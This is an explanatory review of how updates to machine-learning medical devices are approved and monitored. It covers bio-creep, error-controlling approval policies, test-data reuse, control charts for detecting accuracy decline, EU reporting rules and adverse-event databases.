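Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied this idea to medical AI. They were responding to the FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, which didn't specify how to test updates. They expected bio-creep to be a bigger problem for software than for drugs, because a company can release new versions quickly and use earlier test results to adjust its next proposal. A manufacturer may also profit from changing its product without improving it, since competitors find it hard to compare their products with one that keeps changing.

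Under their definition, an update is acceptable if no endpoint is worse than the old version's by more than the margin and at least one endpoint is better. Suppose the endpoints are sensitivity and specificity, the margin is 5 percentage points, and a sepsis alert has 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity. An update that changed these to 57% and 85% would be acceptable. An update to 59% and 83% would not, because neither endpoint improves. An update to 54% and 95% would also fail, because sensitivity drops by more than the margin, although some hospitals might well prefer that version.

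The margin lets a developer accept a small loss on one endpoint for a gain on another, which is often sensible. For example, a manufacturer might drop an expensive blood test from the model's inputs and lose some sensitivity. But even if version 2 is an acceptable update to version 1, and version 3 is an acceptable update to version 2, version 3 may not be an acceptable update to version 1. This problem doesn't arise when each version is better than the last on both endpoints, because version 3 must then be better than version 1.

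Suppose each update lowers one endpoint by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the two endpoints take turns:

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable next to the previous version? | Acceptable next to the original? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No, both are worse |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No, nothing is better |
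| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No, both are worse |
| 8 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | Yes | No, both are worse |

Each update loses only half of what the margin allows, but every two updates lower both endpoints by 0.0125. After eight updates, both have fallen by the full 0.05, and the ninth is allowed the same margin again. If 41 of every 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis, as in the 2026 validation at the University of Michigan, these drops mean about two more missed patients and 48 more false alarms per 1,000.

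### Which earlier versions should an update have to match?

A manufacturer could approve every update. It could also compare each candidate with the last approved version, as in the table, or with the first one. Feng and colleagues tested all three policies, along with two of their own that control the number of errors.

Comparing each update with the first version stops the decline in the table at version 2, but it does not protect later improvements. AEGIS, for instance, fixed its sepsis reference at the first version's sensitivity, so a later model could lose all the sensitivity gained since then without breaching this limit.

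Comparing each update with both the original and the previous version, as the FDA's guidance recommends, leaves a similar gap. Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on both endpoints, improves to 0.80, and then declines in the same alternating steps. Fourteen updates in a row could be acceptable on both comparisons, yet together they would lower both endpoints to 0.7125 and erase nearly all the improvement.

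The two error-controlling policies close this gap by comparing a candidate with every version approved before it. The simpler one has a fixed error budget and works as follows:

1. The developer proposes a candidate and freezes it. The policy tests it only on patients whose data arrive afterwards, so the developer can't have fitted the model to them.
2. The policy compares the candidate with each earlier approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails. Because the order is fixed, every comparison can use the candidate's full allowance for error.
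3. If the evidence is still too weak, the candidate can wait for more patients, up to a set limit. The policy spreads the allowance over these repeated looks at the data. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the candidate has to match that one too.
4. The allowances of all candidates in a recent window of time must add up to no more than a set total. When a test drops out of the window, its allowance becomes available again.

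In the simulations, the total allowance was 0.2 over 15 periods. Split evenly, that is about 1.3% per candidate, compared with the 5% that the simpler policies used every time. The policy guarantees an average of no more than 0.2 bad approvals in any 15-period window, where a bad approval means approving a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved one. With monthly updates, that is an average of at most one bad approval every 75 months, provided the patients and data stay the same.

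With an endless window, the policy would use up its budget without recovering any of it, until it could hardly approve anything. Errors could accumulate over the years if the window covered only one period.

The other policy permits more errors when the model clearly improves. A **benchmark** is an approved version that has also proved superior to the previous benchmark. The permitted number of errors is 0.2 multiplied by one plus the number of new benchmarks in the window, so two new benchmarks would raise it to 0.6. Feng and colleagues deliberately didn't raise the limit for ordinary approvals, because two models can each be acceptable compared with the other, and a company could switch back and forth between them to raise the limit without improving the model.

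### What the simulations found

The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. In the first, the proposals declined in the alternating steps described above. In the second, they improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten periods. In the third, a developer kept retraining the same type of model on a growing set of patients. In the fourth, every proposal was 4 percentage points better than the approved version on both endpoints.

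| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Retraining on more data: average sensitivity over time | Large improvements: average specificity over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.770 |
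| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.778 |
| Fixed error budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Budget that grows with improvement | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

When updates gradually got worse, comparing each one with the last version let through about nine per run. Sensitivity fell by 0.073 and specificity by 0.068, both more than the margin meant to limit these losses. The error-controlling policies approved about one update per run, usually correctly, because the first step down is an acceptable trade-off compared with the original model. The researchers left out the policy of approving everything because it would end with a model that predicts nothing.

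When the proposed updates rose and fell in performance, comparison with the first version approved about 42 updates per run. It kept approving them as the model declined, because even a much worse version still beat the poor original. Comparison with the last version did slightly better than error control. The two endpoints moved together in this simulation, so a declining proposal had no gain on one endpoint to offset its loss on the other. A policy that looks safe with one developer can therefore fail with another, and a regulator can't know in advance which kind of developer it is dealing with.

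Error control also delays good updates. When every update was a large improvement, average specificity over time was 0.753 with the fixed budget and 0.790 when the policy approved everything. Average sensitivity differed by the same amount, so the fixed budget would have led to about 37 more missed cases for every 1,000 patients with the disease. All the policies that allowed updates ended with nearly the same model, so the difference came entirely from approving improvements later.

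The delay lowered average sensitivity even more when the developer retrained on a growing set of patients. Average sensitivity was 0.825 under error control and 0.922 with no checks, although the final models again differed by less than a percentage point. Much of the difference comes from having any test at all, since the two simpler comparisons averaged only 0.840 and 0.845. The original model in this simulation was very weak, with a sensitivity of 0.574, so each period of waiting lowered the average more than it usually would. A device that has already passed a regulator's review should improve less with its first few updates.

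### When the ranking of models keeps changing

The guarantee assumes that a version that is better today will still be better next year. Feng and colleagues tested this by making each model's performance rise and fall in waves. Every candidate was worse on average than the approved version.

When the waves moved together, the approved version always outperformed the candidates and the fixed budget worked as intended. The researchers then shifted the candidates' waves by half a cycle, so that a candidate was better at some times and worse at others. The policy approved less than one update per run on average, but those approvals lowered the final specificity to 0.632, compared with 0.772 for a model that never changed.

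The final figures exaggerate the harm somewhat because they depend on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. Averaged over the whole period, specificity was still lower with the policy, which was meant to keep out bad updates, than with no updates at all (0.687 versus 0.711).

Something similar could happen to a sepsis alert that a developer retrains every winter. A version trained on flu patients may score better in every comparison in January but be the worse choice in July. More careful statistics won't fix this if all the test patients come from January. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest having experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years and using an automatic policy for the updates in between.

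### Learning which policy to use

A year later, one of the three researchers tried to relax the assumption of stable conditions in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020). The best approval policy depends on how fast conditions change and how good the developer's proposals are. Nobody knows either in advance, so the method learns from results which policy to follow. It can also **abstain**, which means giving no prediction and leaving the patient to a doctor or a further test. Abstaining carries a fixed penalty, which someone has to set on the same scale as the penalty for wrong predictions.

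The method, called learning-to-approve, runs in a loop:

1. It starts with several approval strategies, all with equal weight. One approves every update immediately, another relies on repeated statistical tests, and another always abstains.
2. When the developer proposes a new model, each strategy decides how much to rely on each version so far.
3. The software combines these decisions. It abstains for a certain share of patients and gives the others a weighted average of the models' predictions.
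4. When the outcomes arrive, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ is a learning rate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

Suppose two strategies start with equal weight and have losses of 0.10 and 0.30 in each period. With λ at 1.6, the average value in the simulations, the better strategy's weight rises from 50% to 58% after one period and to 83% after five. The software shifts gradually towards whatever has worked lately, rather than switching fully after one good result.

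The average loss over time is guaranteed to stay below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a margin. This holds even if conditions change in response to the software's own decisions, as long as the loss of any possible model doesn't rise by more than a set amount compared with recent periods. In the simulations, the margin was 60% of the loss assigned to abstaining. If that loss is 0.10, the average loss is guaranteed to stay below 0.16.

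Unlike the 2019 guarantee, this one limits the total damage rather than the number of bad updates, and some of the strategies inside the method are unsafe on their own. The method limits damage by falling back on abstention when predictions go wrong. The software abstains at random, at a rate that depends on recent performance, though a doctor would probably want it to abstain for the patients it is least sure about.

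Feng ran each of the four simulations 15 times, with 50 periods and 75 patients in each. In one, conditions changed whenever the testing strategy approved a new model, which made that strategy perform poorly. In another, small changes came every four periods. The other two had stable conditions, one with mostly good updates and one with mostly bad updates. No fixed strategy did best in all four simulations. A version of the method that searched over 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in each simulation. It abstained more when conditions were hostile and less when they were stable.

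#### Intensive care records

The method was also tested on real records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2009 and 2019. The model predicted death in hospital, and a simulated developer retrained it every quarter on the previous two years of data. The penalty for abstaining was 0.10.

The locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Learning-to-approve and repeated statistical testing both kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update did best, at 0.075, and learning-to-approve gradually learned to do the same. It therefore adapted correctly, but there was little in the records for it to protect against. Conditions changed slowly, and the database shifts dates at random within a year to protect privacy, which would have blurred any sudden change. In a second test, on the star ratings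 of Yelp reviews, the locked model got steadily worse, and repeated testing again did slightly better than learning-to-approve.

The method needs accurate outcome data for a representative group of patients in every period, which would be hard to get in a hospital. It also tracks only one measure of performance.

The recalibration method that Feng and colleagues tested on COPD admissions in 2021 also avoids a single yes-or-no decision about the retrained model. It gave that model no weight at first and increased the weight as outcomes came in. Its guarantee also covers only the average loss.

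### Reusing the same test patients

The 2019 policies need data from new patients for every test, which can be slow and expensive to collect. A developer may therefore want to use one test set for many updates, as AEGIS does with its golden set. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, showed how this reuse can cause a different kind of decline. The developer learns a little about the test set from every result, and later models may fit the quirks of those patients.

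In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible one, so every change made it worse. The developer had 100 test patients and 50 attempts. Each attempt changed the weight of a variable unrelated to the outcome, and if the change passed, the developer moved the weight further in the same direction. With an ordinary test at the 10% level each time, at least one inferior update passed in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

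The remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed, and to make every test stricter. Even a pass or fail result reveals some information, because the developer's next proposal can depend on it. With 15 updates, the possible sequences of passes and failures lead to 32,767 tests. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each, and tests that strict block many good updates along with the bad.

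The researchers found less wasteful ways to divide the budget. When an update passes, its share can be reused for later tests. The developer can also specify in advance how it would retrain the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction has to be. This gives developers a statistical reason, as well as a legal one, to write detailed change plans.

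All the corrected procedures kept the chance of approving any inferior update to 10%. In a simulation with mostly good updates and 800 test patients, equal division approved two updates on average, while the method with a written plan approved 5.5. The final AUROC was 0.75 with equal division and 0.80 with the written plan.

The researchers then used real intensive care records from the eICU database to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The developer could test 15 updates on the same 500 admissions, and each had to improve the AUROC and keep the average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the actual rate. The procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller. The first model had learned from only 40 admissions, so early updates improved it quickly and almost any procedure could detect the improvement. Like the MIMIC-IV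 test, this one shows how fast a policy accepts good updates to a weak model. A direct test of bio-creep would need to put a series of slightly worse updates through the policy on real patients' records, and neither test did this.

The six researchers were also partners in a joint project of the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, that began in December 2020. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes the project.

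### Telling a better model from an easier test

Replacing the test set with each update prevents the developer from fitting the model to it, but makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose the old sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.80 on last year's patients, and the new one has 0.85 on this year's. If the old model would have scored 0.86 on this year's patients, the update made the model slightly worse, and the score rose only because this year's patients were easier to classify.

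Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, propose three measurements to separate these effects. All five authors work at the FDA.

- **Learning** is the new model's score minus the old model's score, both on the new test set. In the example, it is 0.85 − 0.86, or −0.01.
- **Potential** is the old model's score on the old test set minus its score on the new one. Here it is 0.80 − 0.86, or −0.06. A high positive value means that the new patients are harder for the old model.
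- **Retention** is the new model's average score on the earlier test sets, with recent ones counting more.

The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential, which in the example gives −0.01 + 0.06, or the apparent gain of 0.05.

The researchers tested the measurements on X-ray images from two collections, changing the mix of sources over four updates and repeating each experiment 25 times. When the mix changed gradually, learning kept up with potential and retention stayed stable. When they froze everything except the model's last layer, retention was still stable, but learning never reached potential and performance slowly fell. This guardrail preserved old knowledge but limited how well the model could adapt to new patients. In a third experiment, with faster changes, the model scored highest when potential was lowest, so the high score came more from easier images than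 from a better model.

Low retention could show that a model is getting worse on the patients it used to handle well, provided the hospital still treats such patients. Burgon and colleagues set no acceptance threshold for any of the three measurements, so a manufacturer would still need an approval policy to decide which versions to release.

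## How often should performance and patients be checked after a change?

An approval policy determines which version of a model reaches a hospital, but the hospital still has to check how that version performs on later patients. "Clinical follow-up" can mean measuring the model on recent cases, for example by counting how many sepsis patients a new alert caught last month. It can also mean seeing or contacting patients sooner than usual because the software that guides their treatment has changed.

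There is much more evidence for the first job than for the second, which is mostly a proposal. The silent trial in Toronto and the 2026 validation of Epic's sepsis alert show that measurement can find problems, although neither study compared different schedules of checks.

### Contacting patients after an update

Doctors already follow up patients this way after changing a drug. When they adjust a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, they repeat the clotting test within days or weeks instead of waiting for a routine appointment. No published trial appears to have tested the same idea for software by having clinics contact some patients soon after an update while others keep their usual schedule.

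The closest evidence comes from calls that clinics and companies made for other reasons. Penda Health phoned patients while it tested AI Consult, which shows that a primary care network can collect outcomes by phone. But Penda made those calls to evaluate the software, not to protect patients after an update. Manufacturers can also have trouble reaching users. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes reports in which the maker of a blood glucose app tried several times to contact a user about a fault and got no reply.

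A clinic could limit the work by contacting only the patients whose treatment changed. Suppose 2,000 people use software that advises on insulin doses, and a new version changes the daily dose by more than 10% for 120 of them. A nurse could call those 120 in the first week and leave the rest on their normal schedule. For a sepsis alert, a call after discharge would be too late. The hospital would have to keep the old version running in the background and, while patients are still on the ward, check those that only the old version flags.

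Contacting patients earlier finds more problems, whether or not the software caused them. If the clinic asks about low glucose after one week instead of three months, patients will remember more episodes. A nurse should therefore call some patients unaffected by the change in the same week for comparison. A call can still help the individual patient, however few patients are called.

### What should set the pace

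| Consideration | Check sooner | Check later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of harm | A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours | A poor organ outline costs staff a few minutes of editing |
| Chance that a clinician catches the error | A patient the alert misses never appears on the nurse's screen | A professional reviews every outline before treatment |
| Size of the change | Many patients get a different result from the new version | Almost all patients get the same result |
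| Time since release | The first days and weeks | After several clean checks |

These considerations can conflict. A small recalibration of a sepsis alert is a minor technical change to a high-risk product. Participants in the MHRA's workshop concluded that the technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A better measure is the share of patients whose alert or dose changes, which the developer can calculate before release by running the old and new versions on the same records.

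How often to check should depend partly on the time since release, because faults appear at different times. A broken data feed shows up on the first day, while drift may take a year. Checks can become less frequent as a version continues to perform well, but they shouldn't stop.

Haddock and Rodriguez-Chavez, in *Risk-Based Monitoring for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, report that European and American guidance on clinical trials similarly recommends adjusting the intensity of monitoring as risks emerge. They give no intervals, and it would be hard to set one that suits every hospital, because the time needed to measure accuracy depends mainly on how many patients have the disease.

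### How long it takes to detect a decline

Suppose an alert catches 90% of cases at release and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the original sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With 0.90 and 0.85, the answer is 253 cases. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 5,060 patients to find them:

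| Sensitivity falls from 0.90 to | True cases needed | Patients needed | Days at 100 patients a day | Days at 20 patients a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 69 | 1,380 | 14 | 69 |
| 0.85 | 253 | 5,060 | 51 | 253 |
| 0.88 | 1,471 | 29,420 | 295 | 1,471 |

Waiting for confirmed diagnoses adds to the detection time. If doctors need 30 days to confirm who had the disease, the larger hospital needs 81 days in total to detect the 5-point fall. Detecting a similar fall for Epic's sepsis alert would take longer because its sensitivity is lower to begin with. A fall from 60% to 55% takes about 600 sepsis cases to detect, or roughly 14,600 patients at the University of Michigan's sepsis rate.

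More frequent checks each cover fewer cases. The larger hospital sees about 35 patients with the disease in a week. An alarm triggered when the model misses eight or more of them would detect the fall in sensitivity to 85% in only about one week in seven.

False alarms are much quicker to measure, because most patients don't have the disease. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.90 to 0.85 also takes 253 patients, but these are patients without the disease, and the larger hospital sees that many in three days. On a sensible schedule, software checks for missing inputs and unusual numbers of alerts every day, while the hospital reviews false alarms every week or two and sensitivity only once it has seen enough patients with the disease.

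The small hospital waits five times as long as the large one, but about the same number of patients come to harm at each, because a 5-point fall over 253 cases means about 13 extra missed patients. Five hospitals that each waited for their own 253 cases would miss about 65 extra patients in total, compared with about 13 if they pooled their results. Pooling works well for a fault in the model itself, but it can hide a fault at one site, such as a laboratory changing a blood test, because the other four hospitals' results dilute it.

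### Control charts

A hospital could retest the results every week instead of waiting for a full sample, but this would make false alarms more likely. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that never gets worse has a 93% chance of setting off at least one in a year. AEGIS's alarm had a similar weakness in the brain tumour test.

A **control chart** avoids this by adding up the evidence from all the cases so far and setting one threshold for the running total. One common type, the cumulative sum chart, could work like this for the alert with 90% sensitivity:

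1. The score starts at zero.
2. When staff confirm a case that the alert missed, the score rises by 7.
3. When they confirm a case that the alert caught, the score falls by 1, but never below zero.
4. If the score reaches 50, the hospital investigates.

The steps of 7 and 1 come from comparing the two possible sensitivities. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at a sensitivity of 0.85 as at 0.90, whereas a caught case is only about 6% less likely. On a logarithmic scale, a miss is therefore about seven times as strong as evidence. On average, the score falls by 0.2 per case while the sensitivity stays at 0.90 and rises by 0.2 per case at 0.85.

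The threshold determines how quickly the chart responds and how often it raises a false alarm. These are the average waiting times, starting from a score of zero, for a hospital with five true cases a day:

| Threshold | False alarm when sensitivity stays at 0.90 | Alarm after a fall to 0.85 | Alarm after a fall to 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 350 cases (70 days) | 87 cases (17 days) | 44 cases (9 days) |
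| 50 | 1,670 cases (334 days) | 176 cases (35 days) | 77 cases (15 days) |

The threshold can reasonably depend on how severe the harm would be. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might choose a threshold of 30 and accept a false alarm every ten weeks, because an unnecessary investigation does less harm than several weeks of missed patients. For software that outlines organs, where a professional corrects each outline, the hospital might accept slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms.

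The averages assume a sudden fall, and a gradual one takes longer to trigger the alarm. The chart also depends on the starting estimate of sensitivity. If the test before release put it at 0.90 but it was really 0.88, the chart will raise alarms more often even if the model hasn't changed.

### When a successful alert looks inaccurate

All these calculations assume that the hospital can tell which patients were true cases. That becomes difficult once doctors act on the predictions, because they may prevent the predicted outcome.

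For example, an alert might warn that a patient will soon need intensive care. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 would need it if nobody intervened, and the alert flags 45 of them, a true sensitivity of 90%. Staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of those 45 admissions. Only 20 patients are then recorded as going to intensive care, 15 flagged and 5 not, so the alert's sensitivity appears to be only 75%.

If the ward then loses some nurses and staff prevent only 15 admissions, the records show 35 patients in intensive care, 30 of them flagged, and measured sensitivity rises to 86%. The monitoring report shows an improvement even though the model is unchanged and care has got worse. Conversely, a control chart could raise an alarm when the alert was helping patients most. With sepsis, performance can also be overstated, because an alert can contribute to the diagnosis used to judge it.

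Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem:

- **Withhold some alerts at random.** Feng and colleagues suggested this in 2021 for their recalibration method. The patients without alerts show what happens when the prediction doesn't affect care. But if the hospital withheld alerts from 5% of patients, it would take 1,012 days at 100 patients a day to collect 253 cases among them. It would also be withholding an alert that it believes helps.
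- **Adjust for treatment.** If 80% of patients at a certain risk get early treatment, the analyst counts each untreated patient five times, to stand in for the treated ones. This requires good records of why doctors treated some patients and not others, and it fails if they treated everyone at that risk.
- **Compare patients near the threshold.** A patient just below the alert threshold is much like a patient just above it, but staff receive an alert for only one of them. Comparing the two groups can show what the alert changes. It gives little information about patients at very high risk.
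- **Judge the patient's condition at the time of the alert.** Reviewers can read the record up to that moment, without seeing the alert or what happened next, and decide whether the patient was already deteriorating. This takes expert time, and reviewers may disagree.

Chart review is probably the most practical of these methods for a single hospital, at least for a sample of patients. Whatever method it uses, the hospital should record whether staff saw each alert and how quickly they acted, so that it can tell a change in the model from a change in how staff respond.

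### What European law requires

European law sets minimum intervals for reports according to the device's risk class, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Almost all medical device software is at least class IIa, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, so hardly any AI falls into class I. A sepsis alert would probably be in class IIb or III, because a missed case can cause serious harm or death.

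The Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers two duties. The first is **post-market clinical follow-up**, which means continuing to collect clinical data on the device under a written plan, for example through a study or a patient registry. A manufacturer must justify any decision not to do this. The duty doesn't require a doctor to see each patient again after an update. The second is the **periodic safety update report**, in which the manufacturer combines the follow-up findings with incident reports and sales figures and reassesses whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks.

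| Class | Clinical follow-up | Safety report now | Safety report under the proposed reform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIa | Throughout the device's life, according to the plan | When necessary, and at least every two years | When necessary |
| IIb | Throughout the device's life, according to the plan | At least every year | After the first year, then every two years or after a significant change |
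| III | The same, with an updated evaluation at least every year | At least every year | After the first year, then every two years or after a significant change |

The last column comes from the European Commission's December 2025 proposal, as summarised in Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The Commission would also give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* explains that the longer deadline wouldn't apply to deaths, serious deterioration in health or threats to public health.

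None of this is law yet, so the current intervals still apply. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states agreed their own negotiating position in December 2026. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would leave gaps in safety. Its members earn money from such checks, so they have an interest in the outcome.

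The reform could matter more for adaptive systems than for other devices. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that manufacturers could make the changes listed in an agreed plan without prior notification. A manufacturer that retrained an alert every three months could release eight versions between one safety report and the next, unless some of the updates counted as significant changes. Even annual reports are too slow to protect patients from a bad update, so the plan would need to include faster checks.

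### What adverse-event reports miss

The US FDA relies heavily on reports of individual events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

Most of the reports concerned very few products. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and the Dario blood glucose app for 275, together 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues say that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but in their table the four largest product categories account for only 82%. Reports were heavily concentrated by either figure, but that doesn't mean these products were the worst, since the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the makers of these products may have been more careful about reporting.

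The reports were also incomplete. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general, and none gave the location. Two reports recorded a death, both in users of the glucose app, but neither linked the death to the device. In another case, the maker of a heart scan analysis reported an injury after a false negative result, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

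Better forms would fix some of this, but they wouldn't reveal gradual decline. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but no single patient's result would show it. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and then neither they nor the manufacturer files a report.

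A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device has no problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and searched both MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no report for 826 of the devices, yet 22 of those had been recalled, accounting for just over half of the 43 recalls in the study. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names.

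Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. They also want quarterly performance reports that check whether similar patients get similar results. Three months is a reasonable interval for a widely used product. But a hospital with 20 patients a day would see only about 91 true cases in three months, so the manufacturer would have to combine data from at least three such hospitals to detect a 5-point fall in sensitivity.

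### A warning that doesn't wait for outcomes

Researchers at Stanford University have tried to avoid the label delay with an ensemble monitoring model, which uses five other AI models to check each result as it appears. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested it on software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

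The researchers trained the five models to do the same job as the commercial software. Each model analyzes the scan independently, and the system counts how many agree with the commercial result. The radiologist can have more confidence in that result if all five agree, and should take a closer look if few or none do. The method doesn't need the commercial model's code or parameters, which hospitals rarely have.

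On 2,919 scans, an FDA-cleared product and the five models produced these results:

| | Product correct | Product wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on about 9% of scans when all five agreed and on 35% when at least one disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, though the product was still right on most of the scans where it occurred. The 138 unanimous errors mostly involved very small bleeds or features that look like blood, which radiologists also find hard.

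The researchers then set thresholds for a low-confidence warning and estimated what would happen if radiologists corrected every error it flagged:

| Share of patients with a bleed | Positive results: relative gain in accuracy | Positive results: false warnings | Negative results: relative gain in accuracy | Negative results: false warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
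| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Warnings about positive results look worthwhile in every setting. Warnings about negative results help much less where bleeds are rare, because nearly all of the product's negative results there are already correct. The two kinds of percentage aren't directly comparable, since missing a bleed is far worse than reading a scan twice. The gains are upper limits, because real radiologists would overlook some of the flagged errors.

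Tracking agreement over time is the more interesting use for follow-up after an update. A sudden drop could reveal a problem within days, long before anyone had confirmed the diagnoses. The researchers suggest this but didn't test it. It could fail if a new type of scanner caused all six models to make the same errors, because they would keep agreeing. An update could also lower agreement by making the product better than the models that check it, so the hospital would still need confirmed diagnoses to tell whether the product had improved or got worse.

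In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, the same group (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. An independent body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee it. The brief also reports that the method worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups, and that each new use needs its own labelled cases for training.

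### Deciding which devices to watch

The FDA hasn't set a general schedule for checking AI devices after release. In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the agency asked how hospitals and companies measure performance in real use and over what period, how they balance expert review against automated checks, and what should trigger a closer look. It wanted methods already in use at scale and stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance. The answers will matter more if regulators start to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring.

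*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy think tank, proposes concentrating on the devices most likely to change. Coleman and Pencina argue that monitoring every device equally would waste money and favour large hospitals and companies. Their voluntary scheme covers devices with a medium or high risk of harm whose output is unstable, meaning that the same input can produce different results at different times. Other devices would be monitored through existing safety reports.

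For a device that keeps learning after release, the manufacturer would repeat its original test at one, three, six and twelve months, then once a year. It would reuse the test data from the FDA application, so the hospital wouldn't have to label new cases. For a device whose design makes its output vary, such as one built on a large language model, the hospital would instead track errors in daily use. Hospitals with the same product would pool summaries of their results in a shared registry, which could show whether a problem affected every site or only one.

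Reusing the test data makes the schedule cheap and avoids the wait for new cases. But a model could pass any fixed test every year while getting worse on the hospital's current patients. The hospital can add its own cases, but it then has to pay to label them, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

The focus on unstable output would also leave out some devices that need monitoring. Under the proposal, a locked model trained on representative data would normally get no extra surveillance. Yet Epic's first sepsis model was locked, and its alerts surged when COVID-19 arrived.

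The proposed intervals are plausible but untested, and Coleman and Pencina call for pilot studies. In the study by Ren and colleagues, half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, when the schedule would already have dropped to one test a year. Those recalls involved many kinds of fault, and some may have existed for months before anyone noticed. If a manufacturer updates a device in separate releases, it would make sense to restart the schedule at one month after each major update, because a year of good results from the previous version is weak evidence about the new one.

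## How would these controls apply to generative AI devices?

A manufacturer can restart a monitoring schedule after each update only if it knows that the update has happened. Generative AI devices, which produce new text, images or other content, may change without the manufacturer knowing, because many of them would run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains, hosts and updates.

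The inputs and outputs are also harder to define. A sepsis alert reads a fixed list of measurements and returns a score, whereas a device that advises patients must respond to whatever they type and may answer the same question differently on different days. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the parts that can change: the model, the built-in instructions (the prompt), the way the device retrieves documents, the output filters, the software that coordinates these steps, and the user interface.

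Generative AI can rule out some of the usual guardrails. A manufacturer can't limit inputs to a fixed list if its device accepts free text, and it can't freeze parameters that belong to another company. It can still narrow the intended use, filter the device's answers, and control its own prompt and documents.

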